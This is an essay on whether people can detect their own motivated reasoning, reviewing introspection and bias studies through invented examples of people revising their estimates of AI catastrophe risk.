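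About half of the people choosing homes went by one feature and could get a perfect correlation by naming it, but the second row shows that these people do not explain the result. Participants were much less accurate about the rule they had used, and more than half got some part of it wrong. They knew which features had mattered to them better than they knew how they had combined them. Similarly, Ana might be right that the engineer influenced her more than the essay did, but wrong that she weighed everything she had read.

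The observers in the table correspond to the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant experiment. To make the comparison a hard test, Morris and colleagues had each observer watch all 100 choices of one participant and click on the same option each time, and paid the observer a bonus for correctly describing how that person had chosen. The participants got no such bonus, but their descriptions were still more accurate. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much.

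The observers saw the same choices as the choosers and had the same general knowledge. If the choosers had worked out their weights by looking back over their choices, or by thinking about what anyone wants in a home, the observers should have done about as well. The choosers must have had some other source of information. Morris and colleagues compare this to hearing a song in your head, rather than inferring that there is one because you have been humming.

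That something else might still be inference from private information. A woman who knows she has always hated small rooms could deduce that size affected her choice. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers were also no more accurate when they resembled the chooser in age, race and so on, though they might have been if people were relying on theories shared within their own group. Morris and colleagues accept that this doesn't settle the matter. They suggest influencing people's choices with a subtle visual cue whose effect nobody would guess, then asking them whether the way they chose had changed. A correct answer would be hard to explain without introspection.

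The researchers also described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists underestimated how closely reported weights would match fitted weights, predicting a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them, and senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for the choice rule was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

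People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured reliably explained why. A reasoning test didn't predict accuracy, and neither did questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had into themselves. Ana may be one of the accurate people, but feeling that she knows her own mind well is little evidence that she is.

### Motives people are willing to admit

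The weight someone gives to a kitchen is not a motive for believing anything. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) provide better evidence about motives in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*. They doubted the usual assumption that people reason in a biased way only when they think they are being objective. Someone who believes she ought to let a moral concern affect her beliefs has no need to hide its influence from herself.

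In their first pair of studies, 347 people considered factual claims, such as that God exists, that genetically modified food is safe or that animals feel emotions as humans do. They rated how sure they were, how far their evidence supported the claim, and how much good it would do to believe it. Some of the benefits were moral, such as being a better friend and family member, and others were practical, such as having an easier life or being more popular.

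Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people usually believed what they thought their evidence favoured. When people thought the evidence did not favour a claim, they believed it only about 17% of the time. For the fifth of beliefs with the highest moral value, they did so 43% of the time and mostly felt justified. Practical benefits, such as a belief being pleasant or useful, did not help to predict what people believed once evidence and moral value were taken into account. But when people divided up their reasons for a belief, they gave 59% to evidence, 16% to moral benefits and 12% to practical ones, so they acknowledged some role for convenience.

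These studies could not show whether people were right about what had influenced them. To test that, Cusimano and Lombrozo needed to produce a bias and then ask people about it. They found two similar studies of tipping in Houston restaurants from the 1990s, one reporting that white customers left larger tips than other customers and one reporting no difference. In their second study, 1,070 people read about the methods of one of the tipping studies. Half also learned its results, while the rest learned only what question the researchers had asked.

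Learning that a study had found no difference did not change people's ratings of its quality, but learning that it had found one lowered their average rating from 3.84 to 3.49 on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated how much they had been influenced by their views on whether judging people by race is disrespectful. The average was 4.24 in the group that showed the bias, and between 3.4 and 3.6 in the groups that read the other study or only learned the aims of this one. People did not claim more influence from their views about judging by sex, which had no bearing on the result. Across all groups, 74% said their views about race had influenced them the right amount.

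The ratings tracked bias across groups, but they are a poor guide to whether any one person was biased. People in the groups without a measurable bias still reported a fair amount of influence, and ratings varied widely within every group. Based on a rough calculation from the averages and the spread, a random member of the biased group would have given a higher rating than a random member of an unbiased group only about 60% of the time.

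The third study, with 700 people, tested for the bias blind spot. Participants accepted the tipping study's conclusion 70% of the time when it found no racial difference, compared with 53% when it found one. Those who rejected the unwelcome finding thought concern about respect had affected them as much as other participants, so they no longer showed a blind spot about that concern. But participants in general still saw more wishful thinking in others than in themselves.

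In the fourth study, 800 people read a finding about teenagers with gender dysphoria who had taken puberty blockers. Some read that the teenagers' psychological functioning had improved, and others that their dysphoria had not. Participants who worried more about teenagers getting treatment and regretting it were readier to accept the finding that dysphoria had not improved, while those who worried more about teenagers needing treatment and never getting it were readier to accept the finding that functioning had. This held even after Cusimano and Lombrozo controlled for participants' prior beliefs. Participants tended to name the concern that fitted their verdict, and over three-quarters said they had given each concern the right weight.

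These results count against the idea that people can never tell when a motive is affecting their judgment. But nobody asked outside observers the same questions. Someone who knows that you find a conclusion disrespectful, and that you rejected a study supporting it, could guess that your objection to the conclusion affected your judgment of the study. Participants may have made the same guess about themselves. That would still be useful self-knowledge, though they would have reached it in the way Nisbett and Wilson described. Cusimano and Lombrozo conclude only that people are sometimes ignorant of their biases and sometimes not.

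### People who approve of believing what feels good

Ana's motive was comfort, which most people in these studies did not treat as a proper reason for belief, though some people do. For a doctoral dissertation at the University of British Columbia, *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) asked people what should guide their factual beliefs. They fell roughly into three groups. Empiricists valued accuracy well above everything else, and moralists valued morality alongside accuracy. A third group, which he calls indiscriminates, also approved of emotional reasons and, to a lesser degree, social ones, agreeing, for instance, that it is important to believe things that make you feel good.

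Jettinghoff then gave 1,262 people a test of emotional or analytic intelligence and told them, regardless of their actual scores, that they had scored 20 percentiles above or below what they expected. They rated the skill's usefulness before and after hearing this. On average, bad news lowered the ratings relative to good news by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Only the indiscriminates, a fifth of the sample, showed a detectable effect. A repeat with 1,264 people gave the same pattern. If this held for AI risk, Ana could learn something about her revision by asking herself whether it is all right to believe things because they are comforting. If she thinks it is, she should consider it somewhat more likely that she has done so.

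But people completed the questionnaire about their principles after the test, so the feedback could have influenced their answers. People can also approve of emotional reasons without noticing when they have one. Jettinghoff did not ask these participants whether their score had changed their opinion of the skill.

His later experiments gave more mixed results. In two studies with about 2,400 people, participants read anecdotes and opinions from non-experts about why black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be in prison. They were much more willing to call an opinion evidence when it agreed with their own view. The empiricists did this as much as the moralists, and more than the indiscriminates. In the second study, people who approved of letting their moral values influence them showed more bias, which fits Cusimano and Lombrozo's findings. People who said their emotions had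 influenced them showed no more bias than others, and if anything less. How strongly people said they had stayed rational and logical was unrelated to how biased they were.

### Owing your children hope

Tom, another invented example, has two young children and thinks he owes them hope. Like Ana, he has gone from 30% to 10%. He thinks a lower number makes him a better father, much as participants in the first Cusimano and Lombrozo studies thought some beliefs would make them better family members. He therefore has a reasonable chance of noticing that fatherhood affected how he read the essays, and he might tell a friend so without embarrassment. Ana wanted to sleep, and people more readily see that kind of motive in others than in themselves.

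Tom admits that his children influenced him "a lot", but he still can't tell whether they divided his odds by 1.2 or by 3. He is also unlikely to correct for their influence, since most people who recognised a moral influence were content with its size. Telling him that he is biased may achieve nothing, because he knows he is and thinks he should be.

It might help him more to separate what he owes his children from what he believes about AI. A father who puts the chance of catastrophe at 18% can still plan their education, talk cheerfully about the future and keep his fears to himself at bedtime. If that is what hope requires, he doesn't need to believe the chance is 10%. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral duty can ever justify a factual belief, and Cusimano and Lombrozo don't take a side.

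Tom's explanation could also be too flattering. He may want sleep just as much as Ana does, and "I did it for the children" is a nicer motive to find in himself. A duty can also push the other way. Someone who thinks it would be unforgivable to relax about AI and be wrong may demand more from reassuring essays than from alarming ones, and may know this and approve.

### Training, and what a flat leaves out

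If some people report their choices almost perfectly and others badly, perhaps the second group could learn to do better. Adam Morris, who led the study of homes and films, had raised this possibility in a 2023 preprint, *Invisible gorillas in the mind*. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Morris suggests that people may also miss parts of their own thinking that they could have noticed, because their attention is elsewhere. The preprint's subtitle uses the term "internal inattentional blindness" for this. Nisbett and Wilson had not ruled out that people could be trained to notice more.

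The evidence for this is indirect so far. Several successful psychotherapies, including cognitive therapy and mindfulness-based therapy for depression, teach patients to watch their own thoughts, and many clinicians think they work partly for that reason. But a patient can recover without becoming more accurate about why she does things. In the study of homes and films, the researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. This may have helped, but the study had no comparison group without the instruction. Morris and colleagues suggest testing guided attention in future experiments. Even if it works, Ana would have needed the training before her month of reading, because she can't go back and watch herself read the essays.

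Ana would also have to want to notice. People in the rental task had nothing to fear from discovering that they cared mostly about the kitchen. Ana may have to go back to 18% and sleep badly again if she discovers that a wish for comfort divided her odds by 1.9. Morris and colleagues raise a similar worry about choices between people, where someone may prefer not to know which social biases affected them.

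The task also listed all nine features in a table and asked about each one, whereas nothing in Ana's reading listed "I would like this to be true" as a feature. She might report correctly how far each essay had moved her and still not know whether that wish had led her to read the reassuring ones more leniently than the alarming ones.

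## The view that motive is the wrong thing to look for

Even if Ana discovered that a wish for comfort had made her a lenient reader, she would still have to work out how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some people think she should have gone straight to that question without examining her motive. They point out that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and that a wish can be impossible to tell apart from an honest difference in what people believed beforehand.

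### Charges that fit either side

A woman who is late for her train hopes it is delayed, talks herself into believing it is, and reaches the platform to find she was right. Her hope explains her belief but had no effect on the train. Treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

In the blog post *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), Scott Alexander objects to dismissing people's beliefs on the grounds that they probably hold them only because they are biased. One of his reasons is that everyone is biased all the time. He is a well-off straight white man, and such men tend to be conservative, so a liberal could use that to discount everything he writes. A critic could do the same with almost anyone's background.

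Commenters in the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* ran into the same problem when they tried to explain why superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, had put the risk of extinction from AI far lower than AI experts did. One commenter suggested that AI safety workers have a huge incentive, in money and status, to exaggerate the danger. Another replied that AI developers gain just as much by playing it down, and that the same argument could be made about nuclear war or climate change. He or she accepted that motivated reasoning might explain some of the gap, but wanted further evidence. A third made a similar point about careers. Perhaps only worried people become safety researchers, but forecasters who become worried may also leave forecasting to join them, which would leave the calm ones behind.

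Safety workers would gain from alarm, and developers from calm, whether the true risk was 1% or 50%, so their incentives are almost no evidence of how high the risk is. Other explanations in the discussion were easier to check. For example, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetups of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. The wording of the question may also have mattered, since the general public's estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked differently.

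The law professor Dan Kahan, who studies political reasoning, points out in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that it is circular to claim someone believes a thing because it is useful to them when the only evidence is that it would be useful. An accuser has to show how the motive influenced the belief, for instance by making the person scrutinise some evidence harder than the rest.

People also tend to bring up motives after they have decided who is wrong. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* asks why so many intelligent people have settled on "an unreasonable position" about AI, and suggests a general foreboding about the future combined with motivated reasoning. But it calls the position unreasonable on other grounds, mainly that technology has never wiped us out before. Whether that argument is good doesn't depend on the motives of worried people.

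### Two readers of one reassuring paper

Even a critic with nothing to gain would struggle to identify Ana's motive. In 2025, the political scientist Andrew Little proved that if nobody has measured people's priors (the beliefs they hold before they see the evidence), any motivated reasoner's reported beliefs could also come from an unmotivated reasoner with different priors.

Suppose that Ana's revision came from a single paper, which reports that testers tried to make an AI system misbehave in secret and it never did. A safe system would always pass. A dangerous one would pass one time in ten if the tests are good, and every time if they are bad. Ana thinks there is a 56% chance that the tests are good, so in her view a dangerous system had about a 50% chance of passing. The paper should therefore halve her odds, which lowers her probability from 30% to 18%. Her wish for comfort then divides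 her odds by a further 1.9, which brings her probability down to 10%.

Ben reads the same paper and has no wish either way. If he started at 18% and trusts the tests as much as Ana does, he also ends up at 10%. Their estimates would still match if they read ten more papers and judged them the same way, because it makes no difference whether the factor of 1.9 comes at the beginning or the end of the calculation. A wish and a prior are both multipliers, so nobody can work out from the final figure how much each contributed.

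Asking Ben and Ana where they started would help, but it might not be enough. Ben might have started at 30% too, but been 83% sure that the tests were good. He would then have given a dangerous system only about a 25% chance of passing, so the paper would have divided his odds by about 4 and brought him to 10% without any wishful thinking. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) make the general point that even when researchers know what someone believed before and after, they can't say whether the change was rational unless they also know how strongly the information should have counted.

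The same problem arises when people refuse to change their minds. In *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), Alexander imagines a friend who reports seeing a polar bear in Berkeley, California. You should mostly disbelieve the friend and become only slightly less sure that there are no polar bears around. An onlooker could see this as a stubborn refusal to face evidence. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) likewise note that it may be rational to discard information far from what you already believe. So if a friend of Ana's stays at 30% after reading the paper, that doesn't show that the friend's job in AI safety is the reason.

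### Experiments that separate a wish from a prior

Researchers can get around the problem if they control enough of the situation. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Michael Thaler first asks people a factual question, which they answer with a number they think is as likely to be too high as too low. They then receive a message saying that the truth is higher or lower than their answer, and judge whether the source is reliable. Since they considered the two messages equally likely to be true, neither should make the source seem more reliable. But people tend to trust the message that moves their beliefs in the direction they would like.

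Thaler later used this method to find out which questions produce the bias. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) reports that people don't automatically believe something more readily just because it would be nice if it were true, which is mildly encouraging for Ana. But Engelmann and colleagues did find wishful thinking when people faced a shock or a loss, and a catastrophe is closer to that than to ordinary good news.

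Little and Nunnari manipulated the motive itself. Their test relied on the principle that a rational person should reach the same conclusion whatever order she learns things in. In their first study, people read about ballot propositions, along with reasons for or against them and examples of politicians who had taken sides. An endorsement from people's own party influenced them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. Partisan bias could explain this, but so could a sincere belief that their party supports better policies. If the endorsement had biased how people read the reasons, it should have mattered more when it came first, but it didn't.

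In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. People who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had to argue for it than against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. Those who knew they would argue in favour also became steadily more favourable as they read, though Little and Nunnari had not planned this analysis in advance. If Ana spent her month defending a falling estimate to her friends, that may be a better reason for suspicion than her relief.

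Better designs can also change what researchers conclude about who is biased. Earlier evidence suggested that clever people might be more prone to politically motivated reasoning. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's final beliefs with those an unbiased reasoner would have reached from the same information. More reflective people came closer to that benchmark, and the study found little sign that reflection made political bias worse. Researchers still disagree about how much such experiments have achieved. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a test can succeed only if it manipulates people's motives, and that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

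Ana can't run any of these experiments on herself. She didn't write down how far she trusted the tests before she knew their results, and if she tries to recall it now, she may well remember trusting them as much as an estimate of 10% requires. Nobody can randomly assign her to want a catastrophe, or have her read the paper for the first time again in a different order. Thaler's method needs a source that has the right answer, and nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe.

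Ana could examine how she reasoned instead of what she concluded. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) recommends this for AI systems that analyse data. An analyst with a strong prior and one looking for support for a favoured conclusion can reach the same conclusion from the same reports of election irregularities, so the difference has to show up in the intermediate steps. But Ana's intermediate steps were thoughts she had several weeks ago, and she has only her memory of them to examine.

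### What a convenient belief is evidence of

Ana should check the paper, but her motive can still matter, even if it has nothing to do with AI. If a doctor works out a dose at the end of a thirty-hour shift, her tiredness has no effect on the drug, but it is a reason to be less sure that she has the dose right. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well you have reasoned rather than about the subject itself.

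Worsnip argues in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* that a belief's convenience is evidence of motivated reasoning. One of his examples is a billionaire who has been convinced, by arguments that aren't stupid, that income tax is theft. Motivated reasoning is common and would produce this belief in him, so the belief's convenience is some evidence that he reasoned that way. Motivated reasoners usually overrate the evidence on their own side, so he also has some evidence that he is too confident. If evidence of irrationality should make people less confident, he should be less confident that income tax is theft.

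How much this applies to Ana depends partly on what else she believes. It would not be much of a coincidence if unbiased reasoning led her to one welcome conclusion. But if she also decided in the same month that her savings were safe, her job was secure and the lump on her neck was harmless, unbiased reasoning would have had to give her the answer she wanted four times in a row. Worsnip thinks such patterns strengthen the case considerably.

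The philosopher Roger White doubts that the origin of a belief adds much to the reason for doubt that disagreement may already give us. He says it makes no difference whether people's opinions are scattered at random or line up with their backgrounds. Worsnip replies that it does, because when opinions line up with interests, motivated reasoning becomes a more likely explanation on both sides, and so both have a reason to be less confident. By turning the charge around, the forum commenter showed that we can't use incentives to decide whether the safety workers or the developers are right. But on Worsnip's argument, incentives could still be a reason to trust each group a little less.

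White also points out that he believes Hume was born in 1711 only because he happened to study philosophy, and nobody thinks this should make him doubt the date. Worsnip agrees, because studying philosophy is not an irrational way to find out when Hume was born. An irrelevant cause matters when it suggests that someone reasoned badly.

Opponents of Worsnip's conclusion say you should keep a convenient belief if the arguments really support it and drop it if they don't. A perfect judge of arguments could do that, but Worsnip objects that this is a form of "ideal theory". The rule is little help to Ana, who may have been too lenient with the paper and would be using the same judgment to reassess it.

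Suppose instead that she takes the higher-order evidence seriously and decides there is an even chance that a wish divided her odds by 1.9. If it did, her estimate should be about 18%, and if it didn't, it should be 10%, so she should settle on 14%. But she has no good way to estimate either the even chance or the 1.9.

### Right by luck

Some philosophers think a motive can make a belief unjustified even when the belief is true and the evidence for it is good. In *Skepticism Motivated*, Carter and McKenna describe Tim, an impressionable student raised among people who respect climate science. The people around him approve of the evidence, so he believes that the world is warming. In a different household he would have believed the opposite. He has good reasons for his belief, but Carter and McKenna argue that it is unjustified because he doesn't hold it in the right way.

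In their other example, Rae trusts only French mapmakers. She ignores good evidence in an Italian's work, then later that day finds the same evidence in a Frenchman's work and accepts it. Her belief now rests on good evidence, but only because of the mapmaker's nationality. Ana would be in Rae's position if she accepted the paper's tests because the system passed and would have called them worthless if it had failed.

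Carter and McKenna extend the argument to Diane, who believes in global warming because of the evidence and doesn't care what her friends think. She reads the research on motivated reasoning, learns that introspection is unreliable, and realises that she can't rule out that she is like Tim. On some theories of knowledge and justification, that may be enough to undermine her belief, even though she did nothing wrong. Carter and McKenna are tentative about this and accept that real people's beliefs have more complicated causes than those in their examples.

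Worsnip is not sure that they are right about people like Tim. If someone's wishes lead her to an argument that really is decisive, she in a sense believes the conclusion because of that argument, and her wishes only explain why she found it convincing. To call her irrational, we would have to say that her belief isn't really based on the argument, or add a requirement about how she came to be convinced. Carter and McKenna add such a requirement.

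Diane's worry also gives Ana little help in choosing an estimate, since it counts against her old 30% as much as her new 10%. Carter and McKenna discuss a more usable principle from Katia Vavova, that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A string of convenient conclusions might give Ana such a reason, while having read that people are often biased gives her a much weaker one.

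### How much to correct

In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what people need to correct an unwanted influence on their judgment. They have to notice the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their judgment to make the change. Someone who lacks any of these may correct too little or too much, or correct a judgment that was fine.

Ana may not notice the influence at all, for the reasons sceptics about introspection give. Tom, who thinks he owes his children hope, has noticed it but doesn't want to correct it, like most of the people Cusimano and Lombrozo studied. But even someone who noticed the influence and wanted to correct for it would need to know its direction and size.

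In 2026 Seth Herd, a neuroscientist who moved into AI alignment after working on bias in intelligence analysis, roughly estimated the size of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes. He thinks this bias comes partly from motivated reasoning. He proposes that it enters at several stages of thinking about a complicated question, and that the effects at each stage multiply. He gives each stage a Bayes factor, where 1 would mean no bias. The table shows his figures for a very careful thinker and for a typical one.

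| Where bias enters | Very careful | Typical | Basis for the typical figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.05 | 1.25 | Guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.10 | 1.90 | Meta-analysis of what people choose to read |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.06 | 1.12 | Studies of how people rate evidence |
| Remembering evidence | 1.02 | 1.10 | A few studies with mixed results |
| Framing by trusted people | 1.05 | 1.25 | Guess |
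| Selection by trusted people | 1.10 | 2.00 | Guess |
| Evaluation by trusted people | 1.06 | 1.12 | Guess, informed by studies of source credibility |
| Memory of trusted people's evidence | 1.02 | 1.10 | Guess |

For the typical thinker, these multiply to about 9. Herd reduces this to 6.6 because the biases won't all push in the same direction, though the size of the reduction is another guess. A typical thinker who should have been at 50% would then end up at 86%. The very careful thinker would end up at 58%, someone who selects evidence carefully but is otherwise ordinary at 69%, and someone in an echo chamber who makes no effort at 97%.

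Even the measured figures require further assumptions before the model can use them. In the studies of evaluation, people typically rated agreeable evidence about 8 to 16% higher than disagreeable evidence, and Herd assumes that a 12% difference in ratings multiplies the odds by 1.12. The figure for selection comes from a finding that the odds of choosing an agreeable article were 1.92 times the odds of choosing a disagreeable one. But reading twice as many agreeable articles need not double anyone's odds. The extra articles should barely matter if they all repeat the same argument, but could matter much more if each contains something new. Herd describes his numbers as little better than order-of-magnitude estimates and invites readers to substitute their own.

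If Ana assumed that all this bias had favoured comfort and corrected her 10% estimate for it, the new estimate would be 13% if she were a very careful thinker, 42% if she were a typical one and 83% if she were in an echo chamber. The typical correction would leave her more frightened than she was at the start of the month.

Ana can't be sure of the direction of her bias either. Her estimate was already 30%, so confirmation bias should have kept her near it while her wish for comfort pulled her away. Herd, too, thinks that motives in this field can push people towards alarm as well as calm. If the bias that remained was towards alarm, even the smallest of his corrections should lower her estimate to about 7%.

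Herd recommends that people be less certain and give a range, such as 10 to 30%, instead of a single number. He doesn't suggest that they apply his factors to their own estimates. Ana could give a range without deciding which way she was biased. She could also ask somebody who designs such tests how often a dangerous system would pass them. Whatever her motive, the paper supports 18% if the answer is half the time and 10% if the answer is a quarter of the time.

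## Do people's reports of bias match their measured bias?

Sceptics about introspection think Ana can't see how a wish affected her estimate, and defenders think she might. Researchers can test this by giving people something to be biased about, measuring their bias, and asking them how biased they think they were. Cusimano and Lombrozo did this for moral concerns, mostly by comparing groups. The design closest to Ana's case is in *Self-Awareness Processes in Motivated Reasoning* (2024), by the psychologist Clint McKenna (not the philosopher who wrote with Carter). McKenna had people revise forecasts after good or bad news and asked whether their preferences had swayed them.

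### Good news and bad news

In the first study, 159 students estimated the chance that each of 67 events would happen to them, from attending a party in the next month to dying of heart disease. After each estimate, they saw how common the event was and estimated again. They then rated, from 1 to 5, whether finding the figure optimistic or pessimistic had influenced them. Later they rated how positive or negative each event was, which let McKenna sort the figures into good and bad news. For example, if a student likes parties and gives herself a 20% chance of going to one, it is good news that 51% of people her age go.

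On average, the students moved 6.8 percentage points towards the figure after good news and 3.9 after bad news. A wish makes people move more after good news and less after bad news. So if students could tell when a wish was influencing them, their ratings of its influence should have risen with the size of the move after good news and fallen with it after bad news.

Students who had changed their estimates a lot reported more influence, and the increase was about the same whether or not they liked the news. McKenna suspects that they were inferring influence from how much their estimates had changed. If so, a student who ignored an unpleasant figure would look at her unchanged estimate and conclude that nothing had swayed her.

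McKenna repeated the test in the week before the 2022 American midterm elections, with 378 Democrats and Republicans. They estimated who would win 14 races for senator or governor, saw the forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, and revised their estimates. Their estimates moved 11.5 points when the forecast was better for their party than they had expected and 9.9 when it was worse. This time their own ratings were not detectably related to how far they revised their estimates for either kind of news, although outside observers' ratings of the same revisions did show the expected pattern.

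Participants admitted to a moderate amount of influence. In both studies, the average rating was about 2.6 out of 5, and only a little over a third of the ratings were the minimum. But participants didn't report more influence where the bias occurred.

If Ana is like these students, she may suspect herself because 20 points is a big drop. She would be just as suspicious if the whole drop had come from good evidence. A friend who read the same essays and stayed at 30% because she didn't want to lose her reason for working on AI safety might not suspect herself at all.

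### Whether there was a bias to notice

The students' ratings are evidence against introspection only if wishes influenced the students, and psychologists disagree about whether this method can show that. Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the method can make unbiased people look optimistic.

Suppose a runner believes that 40% of people die of heart disease and that, because she is fit, her own odds are a quarter of the average person's. She puts her chance at 14%. McKenna's figure for heart disease was 20%, which the method counts as bad news because it is higher than 14%. But it is good news for her, because she had thought the disease was twice as common. If her odds are still a quarter of the average, she should lower her estimate to 6%. The method would count this as moving eight points the wrong way after bad news, even though she hasn't made a mistake.

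McKenna didn't ask the students how common they thought each event was, so we can't tell how many were in the runner's position. McKenna got the same results after adjusting for how far each first estimate was from the figure, but that adjustment doesn't deal with the runner's case. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, had already stressed how important it is to compare people with an optimal model when measuring bias.

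The election study avoids the runner's problem because people were forecasting an election, not their own place in it. But the gap was only 1.6 points, and honest differences in how much people trusted the website could explain some of it. A Republican who sincerely thought the website leaned towards the Democrats would have been right to take its forecasts more seriously when they favoured Republicans. If part of the measured bias in these studies wasn't real, some of the people who said nothing had swayed them were correct.

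### Throwing out the other side's ballots

People showed better self-knowledge in McKenna's ballot studies. In Study 4, 384 Democrats and Republicans acted as election officials and decided whether to keep or discard 40 ballots, half counted for Donald Trump and half for Joe Biden. Ten ballots were clearly valid, ten were clearly spoiled, and the other 20 had smudges or stray marks that made their validity arguable. After each decision, people rated how much their preference between the candidates had influenced it.

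Of the ten arguable ballots for each candidate, people threw out an average of 3.4 for the other side's candidate and 2.3 for their own. They gave 83% of their decisions the lowest rating, "did not influence me". Yet the more someone favoured their own side, the more influence they reported. Bias accounted for about 24% of the variance in people's average ratings (a correlation of 0.49). In Study 6, with 392 people and ten arguable ballots, 80% of ratings were the lowest possible, and bias again accounted for about 24% of the variance.

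The ballot ratings tracked differences in people's bias to some extent, though McKenna thinks much of this pattern came from the most biased people. McKenna also thinks the ratings were too low overall.

The second claim, that people rated their own bias too low, is hard to establish. Across all 40 ballots, the average person rejected about 1.6 more of the other side's ballots than of their own side's. If politics changed only one or two of a person's 40 verdicts, that person could honestly give nearly all of them the lowest bias rating. Politics probably changed more verdicts than that, because the average includes some very biased people and some who favoured the other side. But nobody has worked out how many ballots a rating of 2 or 3 should stand for. McKenna's main evidence that people rated themselves too low is that observers gave the same decisions higher ratings.

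McKenna also looked separately at the decisions people had called uninfluenced. Among these, Republicans threw out 45% of the other side's ballots and 41% of their own, a gap of about 4 points, while the gap for Democrats was less than half a point. Across all decisions, by my rough calculation, the gaps were 13 points for Republicans and 3 for Democrats. The comparison isn't exact, because the figures for uninfluenced decisions leave out anyone who never gave the lowest rating. Still, the decisions people called uninfluenced seem to have been much less biased than the rest, though perhaps not free of bias.

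Some people may have noticed a motive and kept quiet about it. In Study 6, McKenna tried to rule out dishonest answers by offering bonuses for accurately guessing how many other participants would discard each ballot. People who were harder on the other side's ballots also tended to expect others to discard more of them, which suggests that they sincerely thought those ballots were worse. But the bonuses didn't reward candid ratings of one's own motives, so some people could still have hidden a motive.

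People may have done better with ballots than with forecasts because a ballot decision is easy to see. A Democrat who has just thrown out a readable Trump ballot knows what she did and can infer that she was biased. Someone who moved four points on bad news can't see that she would have moved seven if the news had been good, and Ana's revision is more like this second case.

### Eleven biases

Adam Morris, who led the study of homes and films, has also tested 11 well-known biases. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025), 727 people across two studies completed a series of tasks, each designed to produce one of these biases. They included anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it; the decoy effect, in which adding a worse option makes a similar one look better; and the halo effect, in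 which liking someone overall improves one's opinion of their particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson's students had denied showing the halo effect after watching the warm or cold teacher.

Participants then reported whether and how each bias had influenced them. Taking the tasks together, their reports correlated with the measured influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many individuals were almost perfectly accurate. The correlation was weaker than when Morris and colleagues asked people which features of a home or film had mattered to them. If reports and biases both follow bell curves, correlations of this size mean that, of two people picked at random, the one who reported more influence would be the more biased about 60 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

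People could achieve some of this by knowing which tricks generally work. *Introspecting visual biases* (Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) fits that explanation less well. People estimated the number of dots in a brief display, matched the size of a circle surrounded by other circles, and marked where a gliding fish had disappeared. They made the usual errors, such as seeing too few dots. When asked which way they had erred, they showed some awareness of all three biases. With the circles and the fish, their answers tracked their own errors from one trial to the next. But nobody had a reason to want fewer dots, so these experiments didn't test whether people notice when a wish biases them.

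Studies differ on how far to trust people who say they weren't biased. In *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, a randomised trial, most participants said that a random number hadn't influenced them, and only those who said it had influenced them showed anchoring. Wilson and colleagues had earlier found anchoring even in people who said they weren't influenced.

People may also give too much credit to influences they approve of. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants reported that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had changed their answers by the same amount. When Ana lists what changed her mind, she names an essay and an engineer, both respectable influences, but something less respectable might have moved her just as far.

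### Admitting to a biased method

Perhaps Ana would do better if she first admitted that her month of reading was lopsided. Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues (2014) studied people who made this kind of admission in *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*. In the first of their three experiments, participants took a test, were told they had done badly, and then assessed the test's quality. Some used a method that focused on its weaknesses.

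In the other two experiments, people rated the artistic merit of 80 paintings. According to Pacific Standard's *What, Me Biased?*, half of the participants pressed a button to see the artist's name before each rating. Half of the names were famous, and the rest came from a phone book. People who saw the names agreed that this invited bias, and they did give higher marks to the paintings credited to famous artists. People who didn't see the names rated both sets of paintings the same. Yet those who saw the names rated their own objectivity as highly as those who didn't.

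In the third experiment, the researchers warned participants about the bias and asked how biased they expected to be. After using the biased method, participants were more convinced of their objectivity than before. Ana could therefore tell a friend that reading about AI at three in the morning, hoping for reassurance, is a bad way to form an opinion, and she might still describe 10% as a fair summary of what she had read.

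Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, also found that people admitted bias more readily in general than in a particular case. They asked 99 Cornell students how much wishful thinking affects predictions about matters such as getting a good job or having lung cancer. Some students judged predictions they had just made about themselves, some judged predictions they might make, and others judged another student's predictions. Those who judged the predictions they had just made saw the least wishful thinking.

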